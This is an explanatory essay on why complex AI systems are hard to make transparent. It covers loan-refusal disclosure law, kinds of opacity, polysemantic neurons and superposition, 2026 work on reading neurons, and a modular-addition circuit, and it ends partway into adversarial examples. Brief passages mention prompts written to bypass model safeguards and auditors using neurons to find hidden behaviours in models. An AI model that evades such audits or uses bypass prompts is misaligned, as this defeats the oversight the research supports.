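# Limits on the transparency of complex AI systems

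## What transparency asks for, and three reasons an AI system is opaque

In debates about artificial intelligence, transparency means giving a particular person or body information about a system that lets them understand, check or contest it. Opacity is the lack of such information, either because someone withholds it or because nobody can make sense of it. Most of the debate concerns learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer has fitted to past examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote, as in older programs. Lenders use learned models to decide on loans, insurers to set premiums and tax offices to choose which returns to inspect. The people affected usually find out very little about the models. Paul de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, observed that tax, police and airport security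 departments guard their models as closely as banks do.

### Who needs to know what

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan, a machine-learning model gives her a poor score, and the bank turns her down. She wants to know what counted against her. If the bank's records show a debt she never had, she can demand a correction. If the records are right, she may be able to improve whatever lowered her score, and if the reason looks illegitimate, she has grounds for a complaint.

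US law entitles a refused loan applicant to a short list of reasons. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official reading of the rule on refusal notices, a lender must name the principal reasons, and these must be factors the model actually scored. The lender can list "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short, and must list "age of automobile" if that mattered, even if the applicant cannot see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan. The Bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. European law requires more. In a case about a customer whom an Austrian phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that she must be able to understand which of her data were used in the decision and how. Under the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm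 does not meet that standard, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might.

A regulator could read many such letters without learning whether the bank treats applicants fairly as a group. To find out, it has to examine how the model was developed. De Laat lists some ways bias can enter: the labels on past cases may reflect loan officers' prejudices, the data may contain too few cases from some groups or too many errors about them, and a harmless-looking variable such as neighbourhood may correlate closely with race. A regulator would also want to know how much of the decision a human still makes. Such questions will soon have legal weight in the EU. The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as the leasing federation Leaseurope notes. The duties for that category now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according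 to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

An outside researcher, who is not concerned with any one applicant and has no power to demand documents, can still learn a good deal if the bank lets her submit thousands of invented applications and record the answers. Journalists and academics have done such testing without the company's cooperation. De Laat complains that it takes a lot of labour and yields limited information.

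The developer who built the model does not know why it fails on some applicants, and she has no assurance that it will behave next year as it did in testing. Disclosure rules cannot help her with either problem, because she already has all the files.

De Laat argues that any call for transparency must specify what should be disclosed and to whom. He distinguishes three kinds of recipient: oversight bodies, affected individuals and the general public.

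### How a learned model reaches a decision

An invented spam filter, small enough to print, shows what there is to disclose. It looks for five words. Each word has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the word's presence counts towards "spam".

| Word in the email | Weight |
|---|---|
| winner | +2.5 |
| free | +2.0 |
| click | +1.5 |
| invoice | −1.0 |
| meeting | −2.0 |

The filter adds up the weights of the words it finds to get the email's score. If the score is above the threshold of 3.0, the filter sends the email to the spam folder. "Click here, winner, for your free ticket" scores 1.5 + 2.5 + 2.0 = 6.0 and goes to spam. "Are you free for a meeting? Click to accept" scores 2.0 − 2.0 + 1.5 = 1.5 and goes to the inbox.

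Training sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values and a large set of emails that people have already marked as spam or genuine. The program scores an email, compares the result with the mark, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds the errors stop shrinking and the developer freezes the weights. She then tests the filter on emails she kept out of training, because a filter can do well on its training examples by fitting their quirks and still do badly on other emails. A person chooses the threshold by deciding how many genuine emails she is willing to lose in order to stop more spam. The bank's model works similarly. Its input variables, the facts fed into it, include income and past arrears. Its score estimates the risk that the borrower will not repay, and the bank chooses the level of risk at which it refuses a loan.

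Anyone who can add can audit the small filter. The sender of the ticket email can see that removing "winner" would still have left the score too high, at 3.5, but that removing "click" as well would have kept the email out of the spam folder. A reader can also spot faults. If training had given "Lagos" a weight of +1.8 because many scam emails mentioned the city, a reader would notice that honest people in Lagos who mention their city start more than halfway to the spam threshold. But the same table also shows spammers which words to avoid.

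The table is readable because it is short, each number belongs to something readers already have a word for, and the contributions are added together, so "free" counts for 2.0 whatever else the email contains. Larger models lose all three properties.

Most of today's large models are neural networks. A neural network consists of many small computing units, called neurons, which stand in layers. Each neuron takes in the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum. A common version is

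activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant that training also sets, and max(0, …) replaces any negative result with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and it goes on to the next layer. The last layer produces the score. In a language model the last layer produces a score for every fragment of text that could come next.

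Because of the max(0, …), the weights can't be interpreted one at a time. For example, a neuron might receive a 1 if "free" occurs and a 1 if "click" occurs, with a weight of 1 on each and b = −1. If only "free" occurs, the neuron outputs 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If both words occur, it outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which the next layer might multiply by 4. So "free" has a positive weight but no effect on its own, and the weight's effect depends on what else the email contains.

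A reader can work out what one such neuron detects and name it "free and click together". But a neuron in the tenth layer has weights on the activations of neurons in the ninth, which have weights on those in the eighth, and none of these neurons comes with a name. According to one hypothesis, superposition, networks even store several overlapping meanings in the same neurons. Large models also have billions of weights, and reading the first billion at one per second would take nearly 32 years. A reader who finished the complete, exact list would have no better idea why the bank refused the loan.

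Like neural networks, systems built from many decision trees can be opaque. A single tree, which sorts applicants by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, is easy to follow, but De Laat describes how developers gave up that clarity for accuracy. In bagging, they grow several hundred trees, each on a different random sample of the data, and combine the results by vote. In boosting, they build 25 to 50 trees in succession, giving extra weight each time to the cases the previous tree got wrong, and add up the results. Each tree is still readable, but no single tree explains the outcome.

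### What there is to disclose

People who ask for "the algorithm" may have any of several things in mind. Sorted by what each would tell a reader about the bank's loan model, they look like this:

| What the bank could disclose | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The procedure for training the model and computing a score | Who gets a loan, which depends mostly on the weights |
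| Training data | Which past borrowers served as examples, and who is missing or mislabelled | What training made of them |
| Weights | The whole calculation, exactly | What the calculation means, once there are many weights |
| Input variables | Which facts about an applicant can count | How much they count, and in which direction |
| Threshold | The score at which the bank refuses | Where the score comes from |
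| Test results | How often the model errs, and for which groups | Why it errs, and what it does with unfamiliar cases |
| Reasons for one decision | What counted against this applicant | Whether other applicants get the same treatment |

The top row causes the most confusion. An ordinary program's source code contains its rules, so anyone who publishes the code also discloses the rules. The code of a learned model can be short and generic. Two banks could use identical code to train models on different loan records and refuse different people.

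People disagree about how much of the table each recipient needs. De Laat thinks it makes little sense to split up the objects for anyone who has to judge the whole, because the stages depend on each other. Skewed records produce skewed weights, and nobody can account for the weights without going back to the records. He therefore wants oversight bodies to see everything. He asks only that applicants get a full explanation of the decisions about them, and he would give the public no access, partly because training data contain details of other people's private lives. He began by defending total openness and narrowed his position as he worked through the objections, so his final position is a fair measure of how far they can limit openness.

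### Burrell's three forms of opacity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell described three reasons why outsiders cannot see how a learned model works. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read or write code. The third is a mismatch between how these models work and how people reason. Training adjusts a very large number of weights at once to reduce error across a very large number of examples, and nothing in that process favours solutions that a person could follow or put into words.

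The distinction is useful because a remedy for one kind of opacity does not fix the others. A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but that does not help a judge who cannot read the disclosed material. Education can fix a lack of skill, and hiring an expert is faster. The mismatch remains even for the bank's own developer, who has access to the files and the expertise to read them.

Researchers have tried two ways around the mismatch. One is to keep the complicated model and work out afterwards which input variables drove a result. The other is to allow only models that people can read from the start, such as the short lists of if-then rules that Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues built to predict strokes. De Laat favours readable models even when they are less accurate. That is reasonable for a loan or a medical risk score, where the inputs are a few dozen named facts, but it is hard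 to see what an equivalent readable model would be for a system that has to answer questions in ordinary language.

Burrell's category of secrecy should be divided further, by whom the secret is kept from. A bank may hide its model from rivals, who would copy it, or from applicants, who would adjust their behaviour to get a better score without becoming any safer to lend to. Companies often give both reasons together, but they call for different answers. If the worry is rivals, the bank can show the model to a regulator under a duty of confidence, and it can tell an applicant a great deal about her own case, since she is not a competitor. If the worry is evasion, the bank is hiding the rule from the applicant herself, and the risk of telling her depends on how easily she could change the facts the model relies on. The risk is greater for her credit card use, which she can stop in a day, than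 for her date of birth, which she can't change.

Lack of skill makes AI systems opaque to some people, but a regulator or a court can overcome this by bringing in experts. Three other causes are harder to overcome: models whose internal workings need not match any human concept, secrecy that protects commercial value, and secrecy that keeps people from evading a rule.

### Whether seeing inside a system is enough

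Mike Ananny, a scholar of communication, and Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, have criticized the idea of transparency on different grounds. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a system could be opened to inspection. But they argue that the demand for transparency assumes that observing a system gives insight into it, and that this insight gives the power to govern it. They think both assumptions are weak.

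People who can see how a system works may still not understand it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, the engineers who had built it could inspect every part of it but could not say precisely where the fault lay. Systems also change. Code, training data and test data show a system at one moment, and a model that keeps learning from new data, on a platform that keeps altering its settings, may be different by the time anyone has studied it. Disclosure can even obscure information. An organisation that has to hand over its records can print all of them, burying the incriminating page in several hundred reams of paper.

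Ananny and Crawford also doubt that understanding a system gives people power over it. Exposure works on those who can be shamed or sanctioned. Data brokers, the firms that trade in personal information, have carried on despite years of calls for openness. If no institution is ready to act on what is disclosed, publicity may only make people more cynical. A policy of informing individuals also leaves the woman who was refused a loan to find the information, interpret it, compare it with other banks' and act on it. Ananny and Crawford prefer to examine the people, institutions and data around a model as well as the model itself.

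Much of this rests on well-chosen cases, but an experiment for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority measured part of it. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 British adults five invented loan applications and asked them to accept or challenge each decision. They warned participants that the lender's algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for correct answers. One group saw a description of all the data available to the algorithm. A second saw which variables it used and how much each mattered, a third saw a mixture of the two, and a fourth saw the mixture plus the exact rule that produced the decision.

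In two of the five cases, the rule itself was at fault. It rejected one applicant with an income of £180,000 solely because of debt collection cases, and another without taking into account an income of £280,000. Among people who saw only the description of the data, 77% challenged the first decision and 51% the second. Among those who could read the exact rule, the figures were 18 and 20 percentage points lower. Yet these participants were better at naming the variable that mattered most, and slightly more of them felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (about 76%, against 72%). The researchers suggest that the extra detail gave people more to work through, or that seeing the rule led them to check whether the lender had followed it, when they should have asked whether the rule was a good one.

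The experiment was limited to a simple decision tree, fictitious applicants and judges from the general public, so it does not show how a trained auditor would have done with the same rule. It also does not show that giving no explanation would be better, because every group received one. The group that did best had received a fuller list of the data than the others, which was more useful to these readers on this task than the most exact disclosure.

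The critique rejects less of transparency than its tone suggests. Ananny and Crawford accept that holding a system to account may require access to its code, but they deny that access is sufficient. In *Transparent to whom* (2019), Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman argue that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. But such an audience needs something to read, and Margot Kaminski, in *Understanding Transparency in Algorithmic Accountability* (2020), objects that the critics call disclosure useless and then accept the exceptions for corporate secrecy that would make it useless.

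A duty to disclose can also change the behaviour of those who must do the disclosing. US courts have reasoned that lenders who know they must explain a refusal will be slower to discriminate. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied this reasoning to the choice of technology. It said that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot state the specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the agency's interpretation of the regulation still requires lenders to give the actual reasons. A lender with an unreadable model therefore has to rely on a method that estimates the reasons after the fact. The circular warned that such methods only approximate the model, and that the lender has to confirm the approximation is accurate, which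 may be impossible with less interpretable models.

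## Whether single units inside a network have readable meanings

A bank can check such an estimate against its model only if someone can read the model. In a neural network, the natural place to start is the single neuron. If each neuron responded to one thing that people have a word for, an auditor could label them all and see which labels mattered in a given decision. Early work was somewhat encouraging. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that around 2015 researchers inspected the neurons of language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

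### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known counterexample is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that early researchers studied. The neuron responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* reports that it also responds to cat legs, and that nobody has found a property shared by cats and cars that would explain the pairing. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things.

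Language models have such neurons too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website). An auditor who labelled it "Korean" would often be wrong, and even with all four listed would not know which one mattered in a particular case.

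Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes two measurements from 2023 that made interpreting single neurons look nearly hopeless. In the first, a rater scored neurons from the 512-neuron model on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did. The second came from a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, which used language models to explain the neurons of language models and counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

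Many researchers then stopped interpreting individual neurons and instead trained sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of features from a long learned list. This extra step makes sense if individual neurons really do mix several meanings. The leading explanation for the mixing was superposition.

### How a network could store more than it has room for

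According to the superposition hypothesis, an internal feature can be a direction involving many neurons rather than a single neuron. A layer of 4,096 neurons produces 4,096 activations for each position in a text, and these are the coordinates of an arrow in a 4,096-dimensional space. The direction for "cat" might combine a little of neuron 12, a lot of neuron 700 and traces of many others. If a later neuron's weights match the coordinates of this direction, its usual weighted sum measures how strongly "cat" is present.

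If the arrows for "cat" and "car" are perpendicular, a car adds nothing to the reading for "cat". But a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular arrows. A network that stores more concepts than that has to use nearly perpendicular arrows, which are far more numerous. The overlap between two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for a right angle and 1 for the same direction. For two random directions in n dimensions, the typical size of the cosine is 1/√n, which here is 1/64, or about 0.016. Even among a million random directions, the largest overlap between any two would probably be only about 0.11.

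This scheme makes internal features interfere with each other. When "car" is active at strength 1, the reading for "cat" is about 0.016 instead of 0. These errors add up when many internal features are active, though they partly cancel because some are positive and some negative. For k active internal features, the typical error is √k/64, which is 0.16 for 100 features and 1, as large as a real signal, for 4,096. The scheme therefore works only if internal features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at any moment. Language seems to meet this condition, since a text about mortgages is rarely also about volcanoes. When few features are active, a neuron can remove the small errors by adding a negative constant and applying the max(0, …) step.

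If a layer has many more directions than neurons, each neuron contributes to several directions. A neuron that contributes to both the "cat" and "car" directions responds to both cats and cars.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show this happening. They made up five inputs to stand for internal features, gave them different degrees of importance, and trained a network to squeeze the five into two numbers and then recover them:

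h = Wx, x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of five inputs, W is the table of weights that converts them into the two numbers h, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, which converts two numbers back into five, and b holds a constant for each input. Each input had a set probability of being zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. When the inputs were seldom zero, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As the inputs were zero more often, it stored more of them, until it held all five in directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

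Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If only the first input is active, at strength 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the remaining two read −0.81. Adding a constant of −0.31 brings the neighbours to zero, and max(0, …) sets the negative readings to zero, so only the first input remains. If the first and third inputs are active together, they nearly cancel each other and both end up at zero, while the second, which is absent, reads 0.31. The arrangement works only if such errors are rare. A version without the max(0, …) step never stored more than two inputs, however rarely the inputs were active.

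So superposition can occur, though not necessarily in large models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a network uses superposition, either. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain why with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty for poor predictions, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

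A neuron can also respond to unrelated things when the network has enough neurons to give each thing its own. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways such neurons arise. Suppose cats raise the activations of two neurons, while cars raise the first and lower the second. The directions for cats and cars are perpendicular, and there are as many neurons as things to store, but the first neuron still responds to both.

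### The case that neurons were readable all along

In the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on interpreting individual neurons too early. The dispute mixes three claims: people can give each neuron a short label, the labels are right, and a person who had all the labels could understand what the network does. The new evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

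Cammarata helped create the view he now attacks. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In InceptionV1, a car detector appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, which they interpreted as a way to store the car feature until later layers recovered it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers it, and he knows of no other published circuit with that structure.

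He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, where he had previously found almost no readable neurons, 99–100% became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broad categories, such as many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for particular cars. These results count against the explanation that networks combine unrelated things in one neuron because they lack room, which predicts that the smallest versions would do so most.

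That is strong evidence about this family of image networks, because so little else changed, but it does not show that every network is readable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image network, neurons were a worse basis for explanation than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. AlexNet lacks the improvements that Cammarata credits, so the result is compatible with his account of InceptionV1 but not with a broad reading of his title.

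Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The model's neurons can take positive or negative values, and he counts the two signs, or poles, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

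One neuron started out in training as a detector of the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to respond to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity arises this way, as neurons come to respond to things related to what they already detect. He calls this process recursive generalization.

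The 90% figure depends on several choices that Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so its job looks broader when a rater includes weaker activations. An automated tool also assigned this neuron unrelated jobs because it looked only at the preceding text, and so missed that the neuron was often predicting "boat" as the next word. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. Counting poles also raises the figure, since a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles. He included an overall number mainly because early readers felt lost without one. It is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, because the models, the tools and the standard all differ.

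### What counts as one meaning

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues replace the rater's impression with a more explicit procedure. For each neuron they studied in another Qwen model, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, then grouped cases with similar patterns into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They treat the texts that activate a neuron as secondary evidence, because texts that look unrelated may require the same computation. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

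Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, go further in the same direction and judge a neuron by what it contributes to the model's output. Whatever activates a neuron, it adds the same list of numbers to the model's running state, multiplied by its activation. They translate that list into words with the J-lens, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

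One of their examples shows how much the choice of criterion matters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, a single neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is as polysemantic as the one for cats and cars, but it adds "John" in both cases. An older automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

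Judging a neuron by its effect on the output makes sense for predicting what the model will write. But a refused loan applicant wants to know which fact about her activated the neuron, and an auditor still needs the inputs to find that out.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* traces much of the disagreement to different standards for having one meaning. Researchers have said that a unit has one meaning if it fires on a coherent set of inputs, if it reliably detects a concept, if a short description fits it, if it plays one causal role, or if nobody can usefully split it further. The same unit can meet one of these standards and fail another. The paper treats only the last two as part of what it is to have one meaning. On that view, the modes that Tigges and colleagues trace are more relevant than a rater's judgment that the example texts belong together.

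### Whether the labels are right

A short, plausible label for a neuron can still be wrong. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then tested the descriptions by giving them to another model. From the description alone, that model could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text is seldom about the subject a description names, such as Colorado. Distinguishing passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would require a more precise description.

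In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the description could replace the neuron. They switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then supplied activations that a model had guessed from the description, token by token. (A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one.) This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The agents could also write texts that made a neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so they had done more than summarise the examples they were given.

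The 73% figure applies to strong activations, and the descriptions get less precise as activations weaken. Tigges and colleagues argue that this matters little, because neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But that increase is an average over ordinary text, so weak activations could still matter in the rare case an auditor cares about.

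Good results on familiar text also don't show how well the labels would work on other kinds of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want to look inside models largely to foresee unexpected behaviour, and asks how well the labels would work on gibberish, on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts written to bypass its safeguards.

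Part of the apparent neatness may also come from how the model is built. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Tigges and colleagues studied, is a mixture of experts, meaning its neurons are in groups called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. A neuron that receives only a narrow selection of tokens will look selective. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, sorted tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as before. Routing in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends much less on which token is being routed, so the same may not hold there.

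The labels have proved useful in practice, which is some evidence that they are not mostly fiction. In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what fires them and what they add, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

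A direction may not have the same meaning at every strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single list of numbers that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added to the model's activations. In another experiment, two lists each steered the model towards their own task, but adding them together steered it towards an unrelated one. Elhage and colleagues, in their account of superposition, assume that strength changes only how much of a feature is present, and that features combine by addition. The same doubt applies to Shone and Dunlap's labels, because a neuron adds its fixed list at varying strengths. But Hewitt searched for directions that behave this way, and the results do not show that the neurons of a trained model do.

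### Whether anyone could follow the whole

Even if every neuron had a correct label, a reader would still have to work out what all the active ones do together, and the number of neurons involved grows with the model. inneratom-ai measured this number in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Following the method of Tigges and colleagues, it kept the most active neurons on each token, set the rest to zero, and found the fewest neurons needed to keep the model's loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

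In all four families of ordinary, undivided models, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises about twentyfold.

| Model family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
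| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading the 286,000 labels for a single token would take more than three days at one label per second. The measure may exaggerate the trend a little, because a larger model starts with a lower loss, so 2.9% of that loss is a smaller allowance.

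The figure for the original Qwen model also depends on how neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) and left a shared expert that is active on every token untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert in the count, that rule kept about 18% of active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share to 12%.

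To explain a particular output, however, an auditor can trace just the neurons that contributed to it instead of reading every active one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this and finds that neurons give as sparse an account as the internal features of a sparse autoencoder, so using a second network does not make the account sparser. Shone and Dunlap studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Such an account would therefore be readable but long, and each answer would need a new one.

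An account that holds for every input would have to come from the weights between the neurons, where superposition may appear even if the neurons are free of it. Layers in a language model pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The list is much shorter than the number of neurons that use it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in this shared channel but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the channel has far more to carry than it has dimensions, while superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a network's weights into working parts, which yielded fewer parts than there are neurons.

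The crowded channel makes the connections misleading. Two unrelated neurons may write to and read from overlapping directions in it, which creates a large weight between them. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) use the term "interference weights" for connections between readable parts that are irrelevant to what the model does, or even harmful. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, had found that many connections between internal features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Someone reading the weights might suppose that such links had a function. If researchers could reliably tell them from the real ones, they could delete them and read what was left. Turner and colleagues are trying to characterise them in a one-layer language model.

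## Concepts and procedures for which people have no words

Even if researchers could delete the misleading connections and isolate every working part of a network, some parts might still do things that nobody has a name for. An auditor could not label those parts, however much time they had. How serious this is depends on whether the unnamed procedures are merely unfamiliar or beyond explanation. In the best-understood case so far, the procedure turned out to be unfamiliar but explainable.

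### Addition by rotation

In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, as hours do on a clock. A person adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the sum is above 112, so 60 + 70 gives 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to do these sums and worked out how it did them. The network had one layer with 512 neurons and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 60 comes before 70.

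The network places the numbers on a circle, like a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. At frequency k, the number n sits k × n marks round from the start, at an angle of wn, where w = 360° × k/113. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. It never has to subtract 113, because a full turn of the dial leads back to the start.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the two coordinates of a point on the circle. It combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

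cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

At frequency 14, for example, the angle for 60 is 156.1° and the angle for 70 is 242.1°. The cosine and sine are −0.914 and 0.405 for 60, and −0.468 and −0.884 for 70. The cosine identity gives (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.79, and the sine identity gives 0.62. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, the angle for 17.

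To turn this position into an answer, the network gives every candidate c from 0 to 112 a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others, but sometimes only just. At frequency 14, the numbers 9 and 25 are one mark away from 17 and score 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, three of the candidates for 60 + 70 come out like this:

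| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by measuring the fraction of variance explained, which is 0% if a description does no better than guessing the average and 100% if it is perfect. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. They also edited the network by removing frequencies from its scores. Removing any one of the five made the network clearly worse, while removing everything except the five cut its loss by 70%. When they blocked the ten directions in which the neurons carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving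 all 113 answers the same probability.

The procedure also began to form before any test of the network's answers could have revealed it. The network first memorised its training sums and did badly on all others. Its accuracy on new sums rose sharply after about 10,000 rounds of training, but the rotation mechanism had been forming since about round 1,400.

Schoolchildren don't add the way this network does, but a few lines of trigonometry describe its method. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on related operations, calls the algorithm "completely understandable". The network had found an unfamiliar use for mathematics that people already knew, so the researchers had the words to describe it once they thought of trigonometry.

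It is less certain how far this success extends. The work took a lot of manual effort even for a tiny network with one task, and 79 of the 512 neurons did not fit the single-frequency pattern well. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) still describes a full theoretical explanation of how transformers do modular addition as challenging. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) predicts that exact analysis will be harder for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because some have no neat formula to find.

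### Patterns in images that people do not see

Image classifiers recognise cats well, but someone can alter a photo of a dog so slightly that people see no difference, and the classifier will label it a cat. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples, and for years they mostly treated them as malfunctions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the alteration often adds a real pattern that is correlated with cats in ordinary photos but that people do not perceive.

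Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) be the strength of some pattern in image x. They call the pattern useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to indicate the right animal. They call it robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. The outline of an ear is robust, but the patterns at issue are only useful.

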